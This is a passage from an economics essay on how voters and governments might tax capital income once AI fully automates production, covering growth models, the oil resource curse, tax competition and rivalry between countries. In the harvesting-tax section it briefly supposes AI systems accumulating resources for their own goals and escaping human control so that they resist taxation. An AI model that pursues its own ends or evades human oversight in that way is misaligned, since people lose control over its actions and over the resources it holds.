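The first term is the value of the starting payment, and the second is the value of its growth. A small increase in *τ* raises the first term by 1/(*τρ*) per unit of tax. It also lowers growth by *r* per unit, which costs her *r*/*ρ*². Her favourite tax is the one at which the gain equals the loss:

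1/(*τρ*) = *r*/*ρ*², so *τ* = *ρ*/*r*

At a discount rate of 4% and a return of 0.788, a voter without capital would choose a tax of about 5%. The economy would grow by 103% a year, compared with 111% without the tax.

With US net output and population in 2025, a 50% tax would pay a voter without capital about $37,500 in the first year, while a 5% tax would pay $3,800. But the economy grows much faster under the 5% tax, and after six and a half years its payments would be the larger ones. After ten years, she would receive $4.5 million a year under the 5% tax and $1.3 million under the 50% tax.

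High returns are what make her so restrained. At a return of 5%, the same formula gives a tax of 80%, and the economy would shrink by about 3% a year. (Workers today would want less than that, because capital also raises their wages.)

If a voter owns a fraction *x* of the average amount of capital and everyone receives an equal payment, her preferred tax is (1 − *x*)*ρ*/*r*, so a voter with average wealth wants no tax. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household wealth, the median US household had about 18% of the average net worth, which would imply a tax of 4.2%. As in Alesina and Rodrik, voters with less capital prefer a higher tax, but here the preferred rate differs by only five percentage points between a voter who owns nothing and one who owns the average amount.

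A consumption tax would also lower her preferred capital income tax. As explained earlier, a 100% consumption tax with equal payments works like a levy that shares out half of all capital. It would affect her choice in the same way as owning half the average amount of capital, so she would want a capital income tax of only 2.5%.

All this assumes an indexed transfer. Someone on a fixed floor gets the same payment however fast the economy grows, so she has no direct reason to protect growth and has reason to vote for a higher floor. Fixed floors do less harm to growth as long as they stay fixed, but indexed transfers give voters a reason to keep the tax low.

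### The harvesting problem

Korinek and Lockwood reach the same tax in a different way. They consider the later stage, when a consumption tax no longer raises enough revenue. In their model, an AI entity owns all the capital, and people live entirely on what the government takes from it.

They suggest that this could describe several situations. A few people who already have all they want might own the AI industry and reinvest nearly everything. AI systems might accumulate resources for their own purposes. Or a government or non-profit might run an AI system for everyone's benefit.

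Each year the AI has its machines and their output. It spends a fixed fraction on its own goals, the government taxes what is left, and the rest becomes next year's capital. Korinek and Lockwood compare the capital to a growing tree, with the government deciding how much to harvest. If people have logarithmic utility, the best tax rate is

*τ* = 1 − *β*

where *β* is the weight people give to next year relative to this year. If *β* is 0.96, the weights on all future years add up to 24 times the weight on this year. The best plan divides the capital in the same proportion, one part to consume now and 24 parts to leave growing, which gives a tax of 1/25, or 4%.

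This 4% tax on the capital stock is equivalent to the voter's 5% tax on capital income, because at a return of 0.788, 5% of capital income is about 4% of the capital stock.

The AI's own goals don't affect the best tax rate. If it spent a tenth of its resources on them each year, the economy would grow by 90% a year instead of 111%, but the best rate would still be 4%. Korinek and Lockwood add that a non-profit AI system working for people would need no tax. It would spend 4% of its resources on people each year and reinvest the rest.

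They think existing corporate taxes could be a starting point for such a tax, since these taxes already apply to entities that aren't people. Today's rules let companies deduct depreciation and interest, which largely exempts the normal return. A harvesting tax would have to remove that exemption.

The economist Matthew Weinzierl finds this less radical than Korinek and Lockwood do. His *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025) points out that most countries already tax dividends, interest, capital gains and corporate profits, whatever modern tax theory recommends. He thinks they do so partly because taxing owners makes the economic system seem legitimate, and he thinks this benefit could far outweigh the harm from lower investment. He also expects lower investment to matter little in a world of abundance.

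The legitimacy argument gives voters a reason to choose a rate above 5%, but doesn't show how far above. The abundance argument is convincing for later years, but the tax would do much of its damage early, before there was any abundance.

Weinzierl's other objection is harder to answer. He asks why AI systems no longer under human control would let people tax them. Korinek and Lockwood's model assumes the government can collect the tax, as do all the voting models here.

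### Impatient voters

Almost nobody without wages would be content with $3,800 in the first year. The payment would pass the single-person poverty line after about two years, but people would have to cover their basic needs until then. If voters insisted on a poverty-line income from the start, they would need the 21% tax discussed earlier, and growth would still be explosive.

Voters might also discount the future by much more than 4% a year. The table keeps the owners' discount rate at 4% and varies only the voter's. In effect, she takes a share of the capital stock equal to her own discount rate every year.

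| Voter's discount rate | Preferred tax on capital income | First-year payment per resident | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5% | $3,800 | 103% |
| 10% | 13% | $9,500 | 91% |
| 20% | 25% | $19,000 | 73% |
| 40% | 51% | $38,000 | 42% |
| 60% | 76% | $57,000 | 16% |

Growth falls below 30% a year once her discount rate passes about 49%.

Some voters probably do have rates in the middle of the table, as the credit-card debts in the OpenResearch trial suggest.

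Even an 80-year-old American who cares nothing about what happens after her death would prefer a tax of only about 11%. She has roughly a 5% chance of dying within a year, which raises her discount rate from 4% to about 9%.

Distrust could raise a voter's preferred tax rate much more. Suppose she thinks the transfer has only about one chance in four of lasting until the next election, four years away. This adds about 36 percentage points to her discount rate, bringing it to 40%, and she would want to tax capital income at 50%. Alaskans might have reason to share her distrust, since a governor's veto cut their dividend by about half in 2016.

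A short horizon has a similar effect. If a voter counts only the next *T* years, and counts them equally, she prefers a tax rate of 2/(*rT*). That is 25% for a ten-year horizon and 63% for a single four-year term. At the 63% rate, growth drops to 28% a year.

Making the transfer harder to abolish could therefore speed up growth. If a constitutional guarantee lowered the voter's discount rate from 40% to 10%, her preferred tax would fall from 51% to 13%, and growth would rise from 42% to 91% a year. The voter would have to believe the guarantee would last, which would be hard in an economy that doubles every year or two.

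### Voters who will soon be rich

The result is even more sensitive to *θ*, which measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value as people get richer. Someone who expects to be a hundred times richer in a decade may not care much about being two hundred times richer instead, and would rather have more now.

If the voter and the owners share the same *θ*, the fraction of capital income that she leaves untaxed is

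1 − *τ* = (1 − *ρ*/*r*)/*θ*

With a discount rate of 4% and a return of 0.788:

| *θ* | Preferred tax | Growth with that tax | Growth without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 103% | 111% |
| 1.35 | 30% | 46% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 37% | 36% | 65% |
| 2 | 53% | 18% | 45% |

If *θ* is above about 1.6, a perfectly patient, well-informed voter would choose a tax high enough to end explosive growth. When *θ* is 2, her preferred tax stays above 50% however high the return is, because faster growth also makes her future self richer and less in need of help.

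The estimates of *θ* cited earlier start at about 1, so the 5% figure is at the favourable end of the plausible range. Nobody has estimated *θ* for people whose incomes double every year.

Korinek and Lockwood note the same effect in their harvesting problem. With *θ* at 2 and a net return of 20%, the best tax rises from 4% to about 11% of the capital stock. With the much higher return used here, their formula gives 34%. The economy would still grow by 45% a year, because the AI in their model reinvests everything it doesn't spend on its own goals. Human owners with a *θ* of 2 would instead consume much of the after-tax income.

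### If later voters can choose again

So far the voter has chosen one tax rate for ever, but real electorates vote every few years and can't bind their successors. In *Politico-Economic Equilibrium and Economic Growth*, Krusell, Quadrini and Ríos-Rull examine how much this matters. In their model everyone works and owns some capital, and the deciding voter is poorer than average.

If a voter without capital could fix all future tax rates today, she would tax income very heavily once and then stop discouraging saving. But a year later she would still be poorer than average and would want to tax income heavily again. Krusell and colleagues therefore look for a tax rate that each electorate would choose if it correctly predicted what later electorates would do. This rate is constant over time, but it is higher than the rate she would choose at the start if that rate had to be permanent, and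 growth is slower.

In this model, voters who look ahead would choose a higher tax than short-sighted voters. They realize that a higher tax now will narrow the wealth gap, so that later voters will want less redistribution and do less damage to saving.

These results don't carry over completely to a voter with no capital or wages. If the owners have logarithmic utility, they consume 4% of their capital each year whatever taxes they expect, so promises about future taxes don't affect their saving. A patient voter who could choose again every year would then pick a tax rate of 5% each time.

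In this simple model with *θ* at 2, voters who could not bind later voters would choose a lower tax, 35% instead of 53%. Owners who expect a permanently high tax cut their consumption because they know they will be poorer, so investment falls by less. They don't make that cut for a tax that covers only this year, so more of the tax comes out of investment in new machines. Growth would be about 27% a year at the lower tax, instead of 18%.

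Repeated votes may therefore be dangerous mainly because they create distrust, as voters fear losing their payments and owners fear losing their capital.

The type of tax also affects how much redistribution people vote for. In *Are consumption taxes really better than income taxes?*, Krusell, Quadrini and Ríos-Rull find that a country can be better off with income taxes because they do more damage, which leads voters to choose smaller transfers. This is a good reason not to assume that a less damaging tax leads to a better outcome. The argument is weaker in an AK economy with a flat consumption tax, because larger transfers would come mostly out of what owners had planned to consume.

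### Do unequal countries tax more and grow less?

The voting models make two predictions that researchers can check separately. Inequality should lead to more redistribution, and more redistribution should slow growth.

Early studies checked only the overall connection between inequality and growth. Persson and Tabellini used records from the United States and eight European countries going back to the mid-19th century, and post-war data from a larger group of rich and poor countries. In both sets, more unequal countries grew more slowly. In the published version they report that this was true only of democracies, as one would expect if voters' choices caused the slower growth.

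Alesina and Rodrik also found that more unequal countries grew more slowly. A one standard deviation increase in the inequality of land ownership was associated with growth about 0.8 percentage points lower. But in their data the pattern was much the same in democracies and dictatorships, which is hard to explain by voting.

In 1996 Roberto Perotti tested separately whether inequality leads to higher taxes and whether higher taxes slow growth, and found no clear evidence for either. More equal countries did grow faster, but more unequal countries did not clearly have higher taxes, and higher taxes were, if anything, associated with faster growth. Political stability, education and smaller families seemed to explain the link between equality and growth better than taxes did. In 2000 Kristin Forbes cast doubt on the link itself. She followed 45 countries over time and found that growth tended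 to speed up in the years after inequality rose.

*Does the median voter model explain the size of government?* uses data from American states from 1979 to 1991 and also finds little support for Meltzer and Richard's prediction that more unequal places redistribute more. *Inequality and the size of US state government* (2021) looks at inequality in capital income, which would matter most under full automation, and finds that states with more of it tended to have smaller governments. States may be a poor test, though, because an owner can move capital across a state border much more easily than out of the country.

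Models fitted to American data also give different results. Ríos-Rull and Krusell (1997), in *On the Size of U.S. Government*, let people vote repeatedly on a tax on all income and predict total transfers quite close to actual ones. Carroll, Dolmas and Young (2019), in *The Politics of Flat Taxes*, let people vote on separate taxes on wages, capital income and consumption. The majority chooses to tax capital income and consumption but not wages, and to pay essentially no transfers. Low- and middle-wealth households support this combination. They presumably gain from untaxed wages, which wouldn't help someone who earned no wages.

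There is little evidence that inequality leads democracies to adopt taxes that slow growth. But most of the voters in these studies had wages, and many may have expected to become richer through work. In an economy without jobs, voting for larger transfers would be the main way for people without capital to raise their incomes.

### What people say they want

In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of Americans said they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

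However, voters have usually rejected universal payments when asked. In 2016, 77% of Swiss voters rejected a basic income. In 2024, Oregonians voted more than three to one against a 3% tax on large companies' sales in the state, which would have funded an estimated $1,600 a year for each resident. In October 2025, about 63% of voters in Hamburg opposed even a trial of a basic income. Americans were more evenly divided in a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, in which 45% favoured a government payment of $1,000 a month to every adult and 54% opposed it.

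These votes are a poor guide to how people would vote if they had lost their wages. Most of those who voted had jobs or pensions, and would have paid for the scheme as well as benefiting from it. Alaskans, who already receive a dividend, have defended it strongly. Some voters may also object to paying people who don't work, and might still object after the jobs are gone. Weinzierl would prefer large subsidies for work, including meaningful tasks that are unpaid today, to a large-scale universal basic income.

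Studies of workers whose jobs could be automated give mixed results. Stefan Thewissen and David Rueda used surveys from 17 European countries and found that people in more routine jobs wanted more redistribution, particularly if they had a good income to lose. In survey experiments in the United States, Baobao Zhang found that telling people about the threat of automation hardly changed the policies they supported.

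Aina Gallego and her colleagues surveyed workers in Spain about policies to slow technological change and to compensate those who lose from it. Workers who were at risk from technology or worried about it were not much more likely to demand compensation, but those who were worried wanted governments to slow it down. If workers in other countries feel the same way, voters might try to restrict the machines long before they have to decide how heavily to tax them.

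## Whether the claims could be enforced

Voters can choose a tax rate, but they receive nothing unless the government collects the tax and pays it out. A government that no longer needed its people might not do so. Even if it tried, the machines might move abroad, or a rival country that paid its people less might grow ten times as large.

### Governments that do not need their citizens

Governments have long relied on citizens to work, fight and pay taxes. Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment brought in just over 67% of US government revenue in 2024 and 46% of Britain's. Binder argues that this dependence has kept governments accountable, and that full automation would end that dependence. He compares the result to an oil state, whose rulers can ignore their people because their money comes from oil.

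A government that relies on wage taxes recovers some of what it spends on schools and hospitals, because healthy, educated workers produce more. If it relied instead on taxes from a few AI companies, it would earn more by spending on power stations and chip plants, and spending on people who no longer work would bring in no revenue.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, adds that European elites gave up wealth and power in the 19th and 20th centuries largely to prevent riots and strikes. If machines did the work, strikes would be harmless, and automated surveillance could make riots hard to organize. He cites research finding that local governments in China buy facial-recognition systems after unrest and that the purchases help suppress it. In this scenario, elites have no reason to fund a basic income and might dismantle public schooling and pensions too. He presents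 this as an extreme risk, not a forecast.

Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier, as long as democracy lasts. Governments now have to let people keep much of what they earn so that they will work hard and start companies, but this incentive is unnecessary when machines do the work. People also tend to see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than a salary, so voters may be more willing to tax it.

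Both arguments could be right, since Trammell and Patel describe what a democracy could do and Carvalho asks whether it would remain a democracy. The point about work is also only partly reassuring, because a tax on capital income would no longer discourage effort but would still discourage building machines.

Trammell and Patel accept that a robot army could make revolutions much easier to suppress. But they don't think democracy has to disappear along with wages, because people can have power through what they could destroy as well as what they produce. AI may spread that kind of power by helping small groups make biological weapons. Trammell and Patel hope that some arrangement could give ordinary people enough power to demand a say without endangering everyone. Nobody has designed one, and a government that feared homemade viruses would have a strong reason to watch its citizens more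 closely.

People will probably have the most leverage before automation is complete. Dorrell describes a strike in which US dockworkers demanded a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries. They won protection against fully automated equipment, but not the ban. A strike by workers whom machines had already replaced would achieve nothing, so workers who want a constitutional right to a share of output would have a better chance of getting it if they asked early.

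### Does oil weaken democracy?

Oil states are the nearest real example of governments that can fund themselves without taxing their people. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviews hundreds of studies and concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, increases some kinds of corruption and helps trigger civil wars in poorer countries. Between 1960 and the review, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become a democracy. A separate meta-analysis of 29 studies also found that oil harms democracy.

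Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this view in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that earlier studies had compared countries that differed in unmeasured ways. For example, a country with a weak government might fail to develop either democracy or other industries, and so end up both autocratic and dependent on oil. They instead followed the same countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no sign that oil made democracy less likely.

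Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed those data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s, oil had no clear effect on democracy. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate when only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person were counted as producers.

Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the money. Foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when governments seized their assets or forced them to accept worse terms. The harm to democracy appeared only after rulers began to receive the money.

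If that explanation is right, public ownership of machines has a political drawback. A state fund that owned half of all capital would reduce people's dependence on private owners, but also the government's dependence on taxpayers. Individual stakes in capital would be safer in this respect, provided the income went straight to people and the government could not easily stop it. Leaving the profits with private companies is also risky, because a government that gets most of its revenue from a few companies may listen mainly to them.

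The evidence is much less clear for countries that are already democratic. Ross reports that some studies find oil makes democracies more stable, some find no effect, and a few find that the effect depends on a country's wealth and institutions. Masi and Ricciuti also find that the effect differs between countries. Schmoll and Swenson write in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that researchers still disagree about whether a general curse exists, although there is substantial evidence that oil wealth stabilizes authoritarian rule.

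Norway is the best case for Trammell and Patel's optimism. It was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, so its voters take most of an income that depends little on their own work. But the owners of a robot factory might move it to a country with lower taxes, which oil companies can't do with an oil field.

Oil states are an imperfect guide in other ways. They still need some workers, and in 1978 a strike by Iranian oil workers helped bring down the shah. They also need soldiers who will obey orders to shoot. Citizens of a fully automated state would have neither source of leverage. But many oil autocracies were poor and undemocratic when the oil money arrived, while some of the first automated economies would probably start with established courts, parties and newspapers.

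### Why Gulf monarchies pay anyway

The monarchies of the Persian Gulf pay their citizens a lot, which we wouldn't expect if rulers with oil money could ignore their people. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) calculates that state salaries, social benefits and subsidies take up about 51% of the Saudi budget, or 733 billion riyals. That is around 15% of GDP and roughly $10,000 per Saudi citizen. Salaries aren't pure transfers, since teachers and nurses do useful work, but Gulf governments have long used public jobs to share out oil money. Kuwait's budget for 2026/27 still subsidizes basic goods, according to Arab Times' *Subsidies continue to ease Kuwaiti citizens' troubles* (2026).

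Other rulers of oil states have given their people almost nothing. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades afterwards. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109.

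Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of being overthrown. Oman's rulers faced an organized revolutionary movement, and they used public services to win over its potential supporters. Oil states that faced such movements had secondary-school enrolment 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than oil states that did not. The effect appears only where rulers have oil money to spend and the rebels want to take over the central government. Rulers usually meet separatists with force, because better schools do little to satisfy people who want their own country.

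Saudi Arabia's response to the Arab uprisings of 2011 fits this explanation. Within weeks of the first protests elsewhere, it announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, jobs and benefits. It has also taken benefits away in calmer times, as in 2020, when it tripled its value-added tax to 15% and ended a cost-of-living allowance for state employees.

Rulers who pay out of fear won't necessarily pay just enough to prevent poverty. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that sharing a large part of oil wealth can prevent conflict, most effectively when the money goes directly to people, but that sharing a small part can trigger it. A frightened government might therefore either pay generously or rely on its police.

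Full automation would probably make policing cheaper. If robots guarded the government and computers tracked every dissident, an organized movement would find it harder to pose a threat. Eibl and Hertog find that welfare programmes tend to survive once they exist, partly because cutting them gives opponents a cause to rally around. This should help people who already receive transfers, but only while the government still fears protest.

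Gulf states also limit the cost of their benefits by restricting who receives them. Only about a third of Kuwait's residents and roughly a tenth of Qatar's are citizens, and the foreigners who do most of the work get few of the benefits. A state with an automated economy could also limit payments by restricting citizenship, or by paying only people whose behavior it approved of.

### Weak citizens do not guarantee high investment

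Growth would not necessarily be fastest where people had no power. If nobody else could claim a share of output, the owners could invest all of it, but they might not want to.

Suppose that without taxes, owners would invest 80 of an economy's 100 units of net output, and the economy would grow by 88% a year. A ruler then takes 21 units in tax, and the owners cut their spending and investment in proportion. Growth falls to about 65% whether the ruler gives the money to citizens who spend it or spends it himself on palaces or missiles. It rises to 94% only if he puts all the money into productive machines.

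Private luxury is the smaller danger for a large economy. If a thousand families each spent $1 billion a year, they would use about 4% of US net output in 2025. Luxury spending can be substantial in a small economy. The son of Equatorial Guinea's president bought a $30 million house in Malibu while most of the country lived in poverty.

Arms spending has no such natural limit. Saudi Arabia spends around 7% of GDP on its armed forces, nearly three times the world average. A government that no longer feared its citizens might still fear its neighbours or rivals within its ruling family. People's loss of leverage is therefore a good reason to expect smaller transfers, but only weak evidence that reinvestment would be higher.

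### Machines that can leave

Owners can also escape a tax by investing elsewhere. Trammell and Patel point out that people care much more about where they live than about where their capital is. They think this is probably the main reason governments tax capital income more lightly than wages. They expect full automation to make capital more mobile for three reasons.

The first is that capital would grow and wear out faster. Owners rarely ship an old factory abroad, but they can build the next one there. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one of them raises its tax. She leaves her existing machines in place but puts all new investment in the other country. At a 5% return, the low-tax country would have twice as much of her capital as the other after around a decade. At a 100% return, this would take at most a year, and with g* at 0.788 it would take about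 six months if she reinvested everything. Rapid wear would speed this up further. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the chips used for AI lose 30% of their value each year, so a country that received no new ones would have about a third of its original stock after three years.

Their second reason is that factories would no longer need workers. Today a company that wants cheap land in a desert must also find engineers willing to live there. Robot factories could go almost anywhere until natural resources became scarce. The third reason is that new technology might let companies run factories in international waters or in space, where no country can tax them on the basis of territory.

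High returns also increase the reward for leaving to avoid tax. At a 5% return, a 21% tax on capital income costs an investor about one percentage point a year. Good courts or nearby customers could easily be worth that much, and after five years an untaxed investor would be only 5% richer than a taxed one. At a 79% return, the same tax costs nearly 17 points a year, and the untaxed investor would be 2.3 times as rich as the taxed one after five years.

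A country could still charge for whatever advantages it had. If its sunshine or security made machines 10% more productive than elsewhere, it could take about that share of their income without driving them away. But if other countries had similar advantages, the one that charged the least would set the limit.

### Tax competition and the global minimum tax

Countries have competed for capital for decades. The average corporate tax rate worldwide has fallen from about 40% in 1980 to under 25%. In rich countries, however, corporate tax revenue has held up fairly well as a share of GDP, because profits have grown and governments have closed some loopholes.

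Much of the competition has been over where companies report profits, which is easier to change than where they produce things. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimate that multinationals moved 36% of the profits they earned abroad to tax havens in 2015. Carvalho expects AI companies to use the same methods. A company could register its models in a haven and charge its subsidiaries elsewhere so much to use them that the subsidiaries reported hardly any profit. He predicts a race to the bottom and gives an argument for it, but no measurements.

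Real investment responds to taxes too. A review by Ruud de Mooij and Sjef Ederveen found that raising a country's tax rate by one percentage point typically reduced foreign investment there by about 3%. That figure comes from economies where factories need workers and local suppliers, so it probably understates how readily an automated factory would move.

The main attempt to limit this competition is the global minimum tax. In 2021, 136 countries agreed that multinationals with yearly sales above €750 million should pay at least 15% on their profits in every country. If a haven charges less, another country can collect the difference, so the haven gains little from the lower rate. The European Union, Britain and Japan began applying the rules in 2024.

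The United States never adopted the top-up taxes, and it threatened to retaliate against countries that used them on American companies. In January 2026 the participating countries accepted a compromise that exempts groups with an American parent from the main top-up taxes, since the United States has its own minimum taxes. Other countries can still impose a 15% minimum tax on the profits that American companies report within their borders. But the compromise exempts many of the leading AI companies from the taxes that were meant to reach profits shifted to tax havens.

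A 15% tax on all capital income would raise about $11,300 per resident at the US net output of 2025, enough for a poverty-line income for every household. The actual minimum tax would raise far less in a fast-growing economy, because it allows countries to let companies deduct new equipment immediately. If companies reinvested 80% of net output and deducted all of it, a 15% tax would raise only 3% of net output, or about $2,250 per resident. Such a tax would hardly discourage investment, but it could not support people on its own.

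The agreement shows that governments can cooperate against tax havens, though they needed about a decade of talks to reach a rate of 15%. It also shows how much such cooperation depends on the largest economy. An automated economy could double in size several times in the years another negotiation might take.

### When a rival invests more

Even a country that kept all its capital at home might fear paying generous transfers. Suppose two countries start with equal economies and a g* of 0.788. One reinvests 80% of its net output and the other reinvests 50%. After ten years the first is 10.6 times as large as the second.

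The next table gives a country's size relative to a rival that reinvests 80%. Both start equal.

| Reinvested share | After two years | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 85% | 67% | 45% |
| 60% | 73% | 45% | 21% |
| 50% | 62% | 31% | 9% |
| 30% | 45% | 14% | 2% |

These gaps come from consuming a constant share of output. A fixed payment to residents leaves a much smaller gap. Suppose owners in both countries reinvest 80% of what they have left after tax, and one country taxes them to pay every resident the single-person poverty-line income. If the payment stays fixed, that country's economy never falls below 79% of its rival's size. If the payment instead grows with the economy, taking 21% of net output every year, the country has only 27% of its rival's output after ten years. A country with a dangerous neighbour therefore has a strong reason to keep its transfers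 from rising as fast as output.

Having a much smaller economy than a neighbour isn't always disastrous, and a rival's aims may matter as much as its growth rate. The US economy is more than ten times as large as Canada's, and Canada has remained independent. Russia's economy was about nine times as large as Ukraine's when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022.

A smaller country can also spend a larger share of its output on defence. If the country that reinvests 80% spends 5% of net output on arms, the one that reinvests 50% could match it by spending 8% after two years and 16% after five. After ten years it would need 53%, more than the 50% it doesn't reinvest. Nuclear weapons might let it stop matching its rival's spending long before then, since they can deter an attacker with a larger economy. That protection would weaken if a richer rival could build enough interceptors to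 stop the missiles.

Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to stay competitive. In an economy that doubles every year, he notes, a two-year head start means four times the production. He also doubts that bans on automation could last, because the work would move to places that allowed it. If one US state banned robots, neighbouring states would collect the profits, and if the United States banned them, China might still allow them.

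A tax is easier to sustain than a ban. An investor who pays 21% on a return of 79% still earns far more than she could anywhere today, and the taxing country still gets most of the growth. But the pressure remains, because she will compare her return with what she could earn in another country rather than with what she used to earn.

### Arms races and reinvestment

Rivalry between countries doesn't always raise investment, because arms count as consumption in the growth formula. If two countries that had each reinvested 80% of their output both moved 20% of output from machines to arms, both would grow by 60% a year instead of 88%, and neither would gain an advantage over the other. The arms would displace about as much investment as a poverty-line payment to every resident would if the residents spent all of it.

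Governments that could plan ahead would do better to build factories first and weapons later. Suppose a country consumes 20% of its net output and wants as many weapons as possible in five years. If it spends another 20% on arms every year, it ends up with weapons worth about four times its initial yearly output. If it instead puts everything it doesn't consume into machines for four years and into arms in the fifth, it ends up with weapons worth about ten times its initial yearly output and a larger economy.

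The drawback of building factories first is that the country gets no new weapons for four years. Its rivals would also see the factories going up and know what they could later produce. The rivals might attack before the switch to arms, so both sides would feel safer building some weapons early. Rivalry would probably keep people's consumption low, but it is hard to predict how much of the savings would go into machines.

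### Would authoritarian states have an advantage?

Authoritarian states might grow faster than democracies under full automation, because a ruler who can ignore demands for higher consumption can reinvest more. China already invests about 40% of its GDP before depreciation, compared with about 21% in the United States. China also installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots each year, which may be a better sign of its ability to build machines than its GDP.

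The Soviet Union is the best-known counterexample, because it invested heavily for decades and still fell behind. William Easterly and Stanley Fischer concluded in 1995 that its machines were poor substitutes for workers, so each additional machine added less output. Full automation would remove that problem, but officials could still build the wrong factories.

Authoritarian rule may also lead to worse investment. Rulers may spend heavily on guarding themselves, and owners who expect a ruler to seize their companies have less reason to build new ones. Daron Acemoglu and co-authors estimated in 2019 that becoming a democracy raises a country's GDP per person by about 20% in the long run. Part of that gain might come from healthier and better-educated workers. If so, the gain would be smaller under full automation.

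Democracies can cut consumption sharply when they feel threatened, as the United States did during the Second World War. Voters may also choose taxes that slow growth only a little. If they chose the 5% tax on capital income that a patient voter without capital would prefer when *θ* is 1, their economy would still produce about two thirds as much as an untaxed rival's after ten years. With a 50% tax, it would produce only about 2% as much. Any advantage for authoritarian states therefore depends partly on how patient democratic voters are and partly on what dictators do with their additional freedom.

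### Agreements between countries

If every country taxed capital at the same rate, owners could not avoid the tax by moving and no country would fall behind. Governments have sometimes forced others to cooperate. Trammell and Patel cite a 2010 law in which the United States threatened to take 30% of payments to foreign banks that did not report their American customers, after which Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy.

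That threat worked because Switzerland needed the American market much more than America needed Swiss banks. Trammell and Patel worry that under full automation, a haven could attract so much capital that it outgrew the countries trying to punish it. In an extreme case, a haven starts with 1% of the world's capital and all new investment goes there. If owners everywhere reinvest 80% of their income, the haven would have more capital than the rest of the world combined after about 13 months.

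A small country could not build that quickly. It would need to enlarge its capital stock about a hundredfold, which would take more than three years even if the stock doubled every six months. Other governments would have time to block shipments of chips and machinery, but not to negotiate over taxes at their usual pace.

Countries that signed a treaty would also need to detect cheating. Power stations and large factories are easy to see from space, so countries could probably monitor how fast their rivals were building. It would be harder to tell whether a government was secretly refunding a tax. Trammell and Patel hope that AI could help by catching violations sooner and making promises to punish them more credible, but they call this hope tenuous.

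### Taxing owners and customers

A country can avoid much of the problem by taxing its residents instead of the machines within its borders. An owner who keeps her factories abroad still spends money at home, so she pays a consumption tax wherever she invests. A country can also tax income earned abroad, as the United States does for its citizens.

Owners can move too, though less easily. More than 30 of Norway's richest people left the country in 2022 after it raised its wealth tax, and the government later tightened its tax on gains that departing owners had not yet realized. Such a tax can only cover gains made before an owner leaves. At a 79% return, most of the owner's future wealth would come from growth after that.

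Governments can also tax companies according to where their customers are, so that companies can't avoid the tax by moving their factories. The sales-based contributions to a public fund that Growiec and colleagues describe would work this way. France and Britain already tax some digital companies on their local sales. But a powerful country may object. Canada dropped a similar tax in June 2025 after the United States broke off trade talks over it.

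A sales tax also works only if customers have money that doesn't come from the tax. Suppose a country has no machines of its own, its people have no wages and the government pays them all a basic income. A 100% sales tax would return half of whatever they spent to the government, which would have to find the other half elsewhere. The tax can support people if there are rich residents to pay it, or if the country sells something the rest of the world wants.

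### Land, energy and chips

Some countries have advantages that can't be moved, such as sunny land, oil fields, rivers and mines. Trammell and Patel note that American companies are building data centres in the Gulf because of the oil there, not the local workers. A country could charge rent for such advantages without driving investors away, but natural resources account for only about 5% of income worldwide. Foreigners also own much of what poor countries have, including about half of South Africa's natural resources.

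Chips offer stronger leverage for a while. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan produces most of those chips. Countries that controlled the supply could refuse to sell to a haven that ignored a tax treaty. Governments can restrict software too. Binder mentions that the US government temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model days after its release.

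Control over the chip supply might not last. Excluded countries would have a strong reason to build their own chip industries, and AI that could do all engineering work would let them do so much faster. A treaty that relied on this control would have to become useful to its members before the first large chip plants opened outside it.

Countries with few machines and no such advantages have the weakest claims. Poor countries have caught up by combining imported equipment with cheap labour, and Trammell and Patel expect this to stop working once labour has little value. If a country started with a twentieth of America's capital per person and both reinvested 80% of their output, it would reach America's starting level in just under five years, but America would grow just as fast and always have twenty times as much per person. Attracting foreign factories would help a poor country only if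 it could tax them, and competition would keep those taxes low. Trammell and Patel expect redistribution between countries to become even more valuable, but they call the hope of achieving it utopian.

### How much a leader can afford to consume

A country that is already ahead can be more generous. Suppose it automates two years before its closest rival and both reinvest 80% of their output from then on. When the rival automates, the leader's economy is about 3.5 times as large as the rival's. If the leader then cuts its reinvested share to 50% while the rival keeps reinvesting 80%, the leader stays ahead for just over five more years.

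The leader could stay ahead much longer by paying a fixed floor. A payment that took 21% of the leader's output at that point would leave it with at least 2.8 times the rival's output as long as both kept the same maximum growth rate. Allies could share a lead in the same way, but they would have to trust each other not to secretly reinvest more.

A government whose country leads its foreign rivals can afford to share more with its people, but it may not do so. It could spend the same resources on arms, or on extending its lead while its people waited. It would have the least excuse to cite foreign rivals as a reason for refusing them a share, but it would also need neither their work nor their taxes.
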